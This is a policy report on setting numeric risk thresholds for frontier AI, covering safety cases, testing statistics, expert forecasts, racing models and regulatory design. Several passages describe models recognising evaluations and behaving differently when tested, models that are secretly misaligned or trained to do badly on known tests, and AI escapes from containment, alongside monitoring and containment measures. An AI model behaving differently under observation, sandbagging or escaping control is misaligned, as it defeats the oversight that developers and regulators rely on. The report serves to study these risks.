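In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new information that it did not have to, some of it alarming. METR reviewed the report's misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed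 none of their conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to differ.

A review of this kind can find weak reasoning, but it can't find evidence that the company overlooked or misread. Anthropic also published a review of the assessment by Claude, its own model, which resembles the deference argument on a small scale. Claude may well catch mistakes in the text, but its review is weak evidence about whether Claude models are secretly misaligned.

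### OpenAI's "north star"

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on September 28, 2026, while training of its most capable models was paused after the containment failure. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", so it does not claim to have produced any that would satisfy a nuclear regulator. But it says companies should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would require a safety argument earlier than most thresholds do, because a model can cause harm during training, before anyone decides whether to release it.

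Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documentation should cover:

- For alignment training, staff and automated tools check the training data and look for tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour.
- For containment, several layers of security surround the model, and testers keep trying to break through them. OpenAI stores records of what its AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
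- For monitoring, the system should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the training run stops automatically.

After the training team writes a safety case, another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk. The team must respond to this report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

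When each reviewer has a veto, the most cautious one sets the acceptable level of risk. If four reviewers would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious escape and a fifth would accept only 1 in 10,000, the run has to meet the stricter standard. This constrains OpenAI more than its procedure for releases, which lets the chief executive accept whatever risk remains. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and none of them has to state a number in advance, so the threshold can change depending on who the reviewers are or how much commercial pressure they face.

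OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to verify the safety case, and plans to pause any affected training if a new problem undermines the case. The senior leader responsible for a training run is accountable for its safety case, and performance reviews take this into account. The company intends to publish its findings after a serious incident. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the company now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

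### Nimrod and the paper exercise

Procedures like these can exist on paper and still fail. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when leaking fuel reached a very hot pipe.

BAE Systems, which made the Nimrod, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work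 without reading BAE's reports.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages such failures. She argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to discount the rest. She recommended that engineers try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also found little good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release has at least as strong a motive as an aircraft manufacturer to favor evidence that its system is safe.

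AI developers may also be adopting the format of safety cases without the engineering methods behind it. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases depart significantly from established methods and are less effective as a result. They illustrate a more traditional approach with two hazards, a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to be aligned. For each hazard, they connect the safety argument to a risk assessment.

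Two remedies answer much of Leveson's objection. Britain's defence safety standard includes the first, a duty to look for counter-evidence and record it. Clymer and colleagues suggest a stronger one, in which a separate group writes a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that a regulator can consider both sides. OpenAI's dissenting report is a modest version of the second remedy, since its writer is a colleague of the people who want the run to continue.

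The other remedy is independent review, and the earlier calculation shows how much it might help. Suppose a reviewer would catch 80% of unsound safety cases and never rejects a sound one. If the developer's case passes, the chance that it is unsound drops from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

The total risk is then about 1.05 in 10,000 per year, only just above the limit. A reviewer who catches 90% would cut it to about half the limit. But QinetiQ's approval did not reduce the risk, and a second reviewer who reads the same documents will probably miss many of the same flaws. Reviewers need time, access to the underlying evidence and the freedom to say no.

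In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He thinks even good reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". He adds that a safety case for one release does not cover other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research.

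An advocate of safety cases could reply that a strict reviewer would refuse every case that isn't compelling. If Westover is right about the science, the most capable models would then stay unreleased, which is close to what he wants. The disagreement is mainly about whether reviewers would actually refuse those cases. HSE could keep an oil platform shut by refusing to accept its safety case, but Anthropic and OpenAI can proceed without an outsider accepting theirs.

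## Can AI risk be estimated well enough for a number to bind?

A regulator that blocks a model for exceeding a numeric risk limit needs a risk estimate it can defend if the developer disputes the decision. Testing can produce such an estimate for common failures but not for rare disasters.

### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails in a share *p* of independent trials, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

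(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a filter stops 300 independent attacks out of 300, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100, by what statisticians call the rule of three. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in a million, they would need 3 million attacks without a miss.

Showing by testing that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, explained this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the alternative of having several teams write separate versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. That works only if the versions fail independently, and proving independence would take just as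 much testing. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a year without failure should give it only about an even chance of running another year without failure.

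Aviation copes by rarely asking a test to prove the whole number. If an aircraft has two independent components and only the loss of both is catastrophic, each may fail once in about 32,000 hours:

1/32,000 × 1/32,000 ≈ 1 in 1 billion.

Showing that one component is this reliable takes about 95,000 hours of testing, which 100 units on a test bench can complete in 40 days. For software, the authorities require a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, and they do not ask for a failure probability.

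AI developers can accumulate test hours faster than aircraft manufacturers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the rule of three holds only if the trials resemble real use, the trials are independent, and testers notice every failure. Attackers search for the one prompt that works and then share it, so a filter that has stopped 3 million old attacks might miss nearly every copy of a new one.

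### When the model recognises the test

A model can also make the trials unrepresentative by behaving differently in them, but first it has to recognize them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then.

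Recognising a test does not mean a model will misbehave outside it. But suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the remaining tests provide any information, so after *n* clean tests the upper bound on its failure rate when it believes nobody is testing it is

3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*)).

If a model passes 3,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean tests would show how it behaves elsewhere. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or study records of real use, but they don't know what share of tests the model recognises, and a model that hides its suspicions well would make that share look smaller than it is.

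### Building an estimate from steps

When testers cannot measure a disaster directly, analysts can divide it into steps, estimate each one and combine the results. SaferAI did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and works through one example in full. In that example, criminal groups of about ten people steal data from firms with 75 to 250 employees, encrypt the firms' systems and demand a ransom.

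They began with a world in which AI gives attackers no real help:

- About 10 groups carry out this kind of attack, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.
- Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500.
- An attempt has a 6.4% chance of success. This is the product of the chances of completing nine steps, such as getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%) and spreading to other machines (65%).
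- A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly in recovery costs.

The expected damage is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Even the first of these figures required several assumptions. The analysts started with 200 professional groups and assumed that 40% of them attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Many sources disagreed about the second 40%, and the analysts took their figure from one of them. Three methods of estimating attempts per year gave 150, 350 and 400, and the analysts chose 200 because they trusted the lowest figure most.

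Next they estimated how much AI would change each factor. Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, considered hypothetical AI systems. For each system, they were told the hardest task it could solve on one of two hacking benchmarks and estimated, for example, how likely an attacker using it would be to get into the network. They gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence in that range, then answered again after a discussion. One scenario needed 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the analysts used a language model playing five different experts.

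Finally, a computer drew random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and multiplied them. For the ransomware scenario with the AI systems of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave annual damage between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, about a 200-fold range. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, and their uncertainty grew as the hypothetical systems became more capable.

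If a law capped the damage from this scenario at $150 million a year, a developer and a regulator could use the same risk model and reach opposite conclusions about whether an AI system met the cap. Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions yet. Their model also leaves out limits on attackers' access to the AI and improvements in defence, two of the things a developer would most want to count in its favour.

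The model is more useful for finding out what the estimate depends on. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. Police records or better reporting of failed attacks might resolve that disagreement, but better hacking benchmarks would not.

### Two groups of experts, two answers

Experts given the same evidence can still disagree, as individual answers from an earlier SaferAI pilot show. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a single step, whether a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts then estimated the chance for groups with access to AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult hacking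 exercises.

The experts worked in two groups. They considered a system that could solve the hardest exercise, which took the fastest human team five and a half hours. The three experts in the first group answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both experts in the second answered 38%. The increase over the starting figure of 25% was therefore 45 to 50 percentage points in the first group and 13 in the second.

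The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills and would benefit greatly from a system that good. The second thought that exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware has to work in an environment where many things can go wrong. The groups disagree about what the test measures, so running more of the same tests would not settle it.

The sample was tiny, partly because Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. But discussion brought the experts within each group closer to agreement without bringing the groups closer to each other, which should worry anyone who wants to base a legal limit on expert judgement. A regulator that had convened only one group would have seen near-unanimous agreement and could easily have mistaken it for accuracy.

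### Orders of magnitude instead of exact figures

One response is to ask for less precision. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system might also fail in a way that no engineer anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

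Their version has assessors search systematically for hazards, by considering a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each route to harm, assessors estimate a chain such as

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it) × P(misuse causes harm).

Assessors then place the result in one of nine likelihood bands. The highest runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. Another scale has six levels of severity. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions, and if they still disagree after comparing their reasoning, they use the highest well-justified estimate.

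Bands prevent false precision but do not remove the uncertainty. If assessors know only that each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the combined probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, so they could not tell whether a model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. Such a limit could still bind in clear cases, such as a model whose lowest risk estimate is 1 in 1,000. The rule of using the highest estimate would also settle many borderline cases, although it gives a cautious answer rather than the most likely one.

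### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Measuring a step directly avoids much of the guesswork. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which is closely relevant to the novice case.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading language models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials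 from an inventory that included unnecessary items. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Participants with AI did better on some other measures. More of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models helped least with exact genetic sequences, which the models often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

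This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it gives little reason to think their effect was small. With the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the confidence interval for the main measure runs from 1.6% to about 17%. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%, by a standard sample-size formula.

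Checking a model against a numeric limit would require a far larger trial. To stay within the limit in the novice case, the model could raise each remaining attacker's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. With completion rates like those in the trial, detecting a difference that small would take more than two billion volunteers in each group.

The result is also out of date, a weakness of long trials that Anthropic had noted when it rewrote its policy. Trials can still help check whether benchmark scores reflect practical ability. Language models had already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, so Hong and colleagues showed a considerable gap between those scores and what a beginner can do in the lab.

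### A forecast of biological risk

Forecasters can consider the whole route to a disaster, including the steps that no laboratory can reproduce. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% per year. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI system could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% on the further assumption that models had stronger safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

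The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% is 120 times the 1 in 10,000 limit in the novice case. A regulator that took the forecast literally would have had to act at once, because a model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. But most of the experts had not expected this until after 2030. Their error of at least five years on a measurable event is a reason to be careful with their estimates of something much harder to observe.

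The trial that summer used models of about the same generation and found a much smaller effect than the experts' fivefold increase. The results do not strictly conflict, because the experts considered every kind of attacker, including skilled ones, and the possibility that AI would encourage more people to try. Still, the trial weakens the case for treating that test score as a sign of a fivefold increase in danger.

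The forecast is more useful for comparing policies than for enforcing a limit, because a regulator choosing between safeguards needs only their relative risks, not the absolute level. The experts might be off by a factor of ten on both 1.5% and 0.4% and still be right that the safeguards remove most of the added risk.

### The space shuttle

Both supporters and critics of numeric limits can cite the history of other technologies. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

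NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was close, while the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 1,500. The flight record had never supported the managers' figure. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th mission, and by the rule of three, the 24 safe flights before it could rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 8.

Critics of numeric limits can fairly say that the managers' figure gave NASA false comfort. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold could give AI companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. NASA's managers produced one even without a legal limit to meet, and a company with a valuable model to release would be more tempted to do so.

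The episode also shows that numbers can expose disagreement. If both groups had said only that the risk was "low", nobody would have seen that their estimates differed a thousandfold. Estimates can also overstate risk. In the 1960s NASA turned away from this kind of analysis after a study put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home at less than 5%. Six of the seven crews that set out to land succeeded, and all seven came home.

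### The reactor study of 1975

The Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk from American nuclear plants. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's estimates were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group still considered the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

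Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The accident began with minor equipment failures, which operators made worse by misreading what was happening. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The study's ranking of the dangers had been useful even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable, and the NRC relied increasingly on such studies afterwards.

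Experience has hardly tested the total since then. American power reactors of the type Rasmussen studied have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be

1 − e^(−5,000/20,000) ≈ 22%.

So the record is compatible with the estimate, but also with a rate several times higher. Fifty years of operation have done much more to improve the data on pumps, valves and operators than to confirm the final figure.

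Supporters of quantitative models of AI risk hope for similar progress, with some reason from nuclear engineering. But reactor analysts studied plants that resembled one another and ran for decades. A frontier AI model may be obsolete within months, before anyone has collected enough evidence to correct the first estimate of its risk. AI risk analysts will therefore have to learn mainly about what persists from one model to the next, such as how attackers behave and how often a type of safeguard fails.

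### Which harms are closest to being estimable

The best candidates for a binding number are frequent failures that people can recognise and count. Self-driving cars are a good example, though they are not frontier AI in this report's sense. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, could cover that distance in under three years.

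| Harm | What analysts can count | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A filter missing known kinds of attack | Thousands of test attacks | Attackers invent new methods |
| Ordinary cybercrime | Incidents, ransoms and recovery costs | Victims and criminals seldom report failed attempts |
| A novice's biological attack | Success at laboratory steps; filter failures | Very few past attacks; unknown number of attackers |
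| A new weapon designed by experts with AI | Performance on narrow scientific tasks | No safe trial of the whole process |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Behaviour in tests; escapes from test environments | No past catastrophe; models may recognise tests |

A limit on the first of these could bind now. To check the 1% target for jailbreaks that Stelling and colleagues suggest, a regulator could draw 300 independent attacks from an agreed set. A filter that caught them all would comply, and a developer whose filter failed would have little room to dispute the result. This limit would cover only one part of the risk.

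Analysts can compare their forecasts of ordinary cybercrime with new losses every year, so a limit on total damage might become workable as reporting improves. Attributing a share of that damage to one company's model would still be difficult. A workable limit is further away in the novice case, because analysts would have to guess the number of attackers even if they had perfect laboratory data.

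Loss of control is the hardest risk to estimate. Analysts can at least count the escapes in the summer of 2026, and if developers reported every escape and near miss, analysts might be able to estimate a rate per training run in a few years. Nobody has comparable evidence for the chance that an escaped model goes on to cause a catastrophe. That chance probably rises with the model's abilities, so a long record of harmless escapes by weaker models would not show that a stronger model's escape would be harmless.

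## Who should set the threshold?

Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare AI disaster precisely, so whoever sets a threshold has to rely partly on judgement. Developers have the most information, but they also earn money from each release and would not pay for most of the damage if one went badly wrong.

### What developers know

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier companies have much of the relevant technical expertise, which is one reason California lets them design their own risk management. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a broader version of this argument, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective.

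Developers don't have all the relevant information, though. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. In the novice case, the developer can measure how often its filters fail, but a security service is better placed to judge whether 50 or 500 people a year would attempt an attack. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that mandatory incident reports would also narrow the gap between what developers and governments know. And knowing the size of a risk does not settle who should accept it. Patients decide whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon knows the odds better.

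Another argument for letting developers set the threshold is that rules written early may lock in the wrong measure. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws first. He now thinks "the risks are clearly here" and that disclosure is no longer enough.

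The argument is also stronger against detailed rules than against limits on risk. A law that required a particular benchmark would go out of date with the benchmark, but companies could still change their tests and safeguards if the law instead fixed a tolerable chance of harm. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds comparatively future-proof for this reason.

Finally, developers can revise a framework in weeks, whereas Congress may need years. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between April and July 2026. That speed is valuable when a new model is dangerous in an unexpected way, but it also lets a company loosen a threshold as quickly as tighten one. People's tolerance for mass casualties presumably does not need to change every few months, even though tests and safeguards may.

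Some developers prefer an arrangement closer to a state-of-the-art clause. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could keep up with the technology and prevent a "race to the bottom". This arrangement would make careless companies follow careful ones without anyone having to agree on a number, but companies would largely define their own duty through their practices.

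### Who bears the risk

The main argument for having outsiders set the threshold is about legitimacy. Freese (2026), in *If the Risk Is Social, the Decision Cannot Remain Private*, sees no political problem with companies taking risks when their owners bear most of the consequences. She objects when a company keeps much of the gain and spreads part of the danger across everyone else. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* likewise argues that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough".

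Governments, like developers, do not represent everyone at risk. A pandemic that began with an American model would kill people in countries whose citizens cannot vote in American elections. Governments can also decide badly or secretly, as the unpublished federal standard of 2026 shows. These are good reasons to demand a public process and international agreement, but they do not make a company's board more representative than a legislature.

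### An invented release

Companies also have a financial reason to accept more risk than society would. In a hypothetical case, releasing a model would earn a firm $20 billion and bring society $50 billion in benefits, including the firm's share. A disaster would cost society $10 trillion, but the firm could lose only $500 billion, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. The example assumes that the benefits arrive whether or not a disaster follows and that the firm cares only about its expected profit.

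The highest acceptable chance of disaster is the benefit divided by the possible loss:

- For the firm: 20/500 = 4%.
- For society: 50/10,000 = 0.5%.

At any risk between these figures, the firm would release the model even though society would expect to lose. At a 2% chance of disaster, for example, the firm would expect to gain 20 − 0.02 × 500 = $10 billion, while society would expect to lose 0.02 × 10,000 − 50 = $150 billion.

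The firm would also spend too little on safety. Suppose an $8 billion safeguard would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. It would save society an expected $100 billion but the firm only $5 billion, so the firm would not buy it.

The gap arises because the firm receives 40% of the benefits but bears only 5% of the harm, which makes its limit eight times too lax. The limit could also be too strict. If the firm earned only $1 billion from the same release, it would refuse any risk above 1/500 = 0.2% and might withhold a model that society would want. Executives also have reputations and families, and may not think only about profit. The companies' voluntary delays in 2026 suggest that some don't. But a rule that relies on executives' consciences lets the less scrupulous ones take more risk.

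### A model of the race

Competition can make developers careless even when they would suffer from a disaster themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

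A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* equally careful teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

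*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 2, five teams and full enmity, each team chooses *s* = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With only two teams, each chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

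| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More competitors, more hostility and, less obviously, more information make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival also takes more risks. But more information can sometimes reduce the danger. If μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities face a 42% chance of disaster, compared with 56% if each knows only its own.

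Suppose a regulator requires all five hostile teams to keep their safety at 0.9. Every score falls by the same amount, so each team still has a 1 in 5 chance of winning. But the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 10%. Every team is better off by its own standards, because its chance of winning safely rises from 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% to 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

No team would do this alone. If the others stayed at 0.9, a team that cut its safety slightly would gain 0.9/2 = 0.45 and lose only 0.2 per unit cut. The limit therefore has to be enforceable. A state-of-the-art clause would not help in this example, because all five teams start at 0.4 and so already match the best practice.

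The model assumes that safety always slows a team down. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one commenter replied that teams need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all. That is true of reliability, which customers pay for, but hardly true of filters meant to stop people who want to poison others or build bombs. The percentages depend on invented values of μ and *e*, so the model is useful for predicting the direction of each effect but not its size.

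Many people in the industry accept the basic argument. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Developers could try to agree on a limit among themselves, but they fear antitrust action if they cooperate, according to an article in *Lawfare*. A limit set by law would largely avoid that problem.

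### Objections to a limit from outside

David Sacks has argued that an AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI", would create long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune (2026)).

The racing model can be extended to test this. Suppose four of the five hostile teams must keep their safety at 0.9, while a fifth team, in another country, does as it likes. That team does best by choosing 0.65, which raises its chance of winning from 20% to about 33%. The total chance of disaster is

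0.325 × 0.35 + 0.675 × 0.1 ≈ 18%.

The unregulated team gains an advantage, as Sacks fears. But the risk is still far below the 60% in an unrestricted race, and each regulated team's chance of winning safely is about 15%, nearly twice what it would be without the limit. The limit would do less good if the foreign team were already well ahead.

A country can also control what it imports. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests barring cloud companies and resellers from offering foreign models that have not passed American tests. He concedes that this would work better on businesses than on individuals. In the novice case, no domestic limit would stop an attacker from downloading a foreign model and running it at home.

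One objection to letting developers set the threshold is the risk of regulatory capture. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he compares the idea to credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complex certification process, while start-ups do not.

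Gomez competes with these companies, but his history is a fair warning. It applies most to procedural rules, which cost a small company as much as a large one. A limit on risk would be easier on a start-up with a weak model, because the start-up could show that its model adds almost no danger. Thomas would also give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the board of an industry-funded regulator, and let a public supervisor veto candidates.

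**Technical capacity.** Koessler and colleagues warn that regulators would need a lot of expertise to check companies' risk estimates and might have to produce their own. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. He proposes a private body that can pay such salaries, funded by a charge on computing power so that it does not depend on any one developer. This would help with testing, but deciding how much risk to tolerate requires much less technical skill, so regulators' lack of expertise is a poor reason to leave that decision to developers.

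**Gaming.** Developers have an incentive to produce low estimates, as described earlier, and it is hard to stop them because small adjustments to the inputs are enough. In the novice case, 50 attempts a year, filters that miss 10% of them and a 1 in 5,000 added chance of success give a risk of 1 in 1,000. A developer that instead assumed 23 attempts, a 4.6% miss rate and a 1 in 10,800 added chance of success would report a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and each of its assumptions might look defensible.

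Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate outside assessors about each step of an attack, so that nobody can adjust the total to fit the limit. That makes manipulation harder, though the developer would still choose much of the evidence the assessors see. A capability threshold is also open to manipulation, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test.

### Mixed designs

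The heads of three leading developers now want outside testing but disagree about who should have final authority. According to Axios, Amodei wants a federal agency like the FAA, which could block releases from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body that would begin with voluntary reviews, similar to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Altman proposes an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any of these bodies would still need a level of risk to test against, and different people can make the four decisions.

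| Design | Chooses the level | Translates it | Judges the model | Enforces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public level, private methods | Legislature or regulator | Developer, with the regulator's approval | Regulator, using the developer's evidence | Regulator |
| Public capability limit, private safeguards | Nobody explicitly | Regulator, by choosing the capability | Outside testers for the capability; developer for the safeguards | Regulator |
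| Provisional number that triggers review | Regulator, subject to revision | Developer | Reviewer | Reviewer, if it has a veto |
| Insurance or liability | Insurers and courts, through premiums and damages | Insurer | Insurer before release; court after harm | Insurer or court |

#### A public level with private methods

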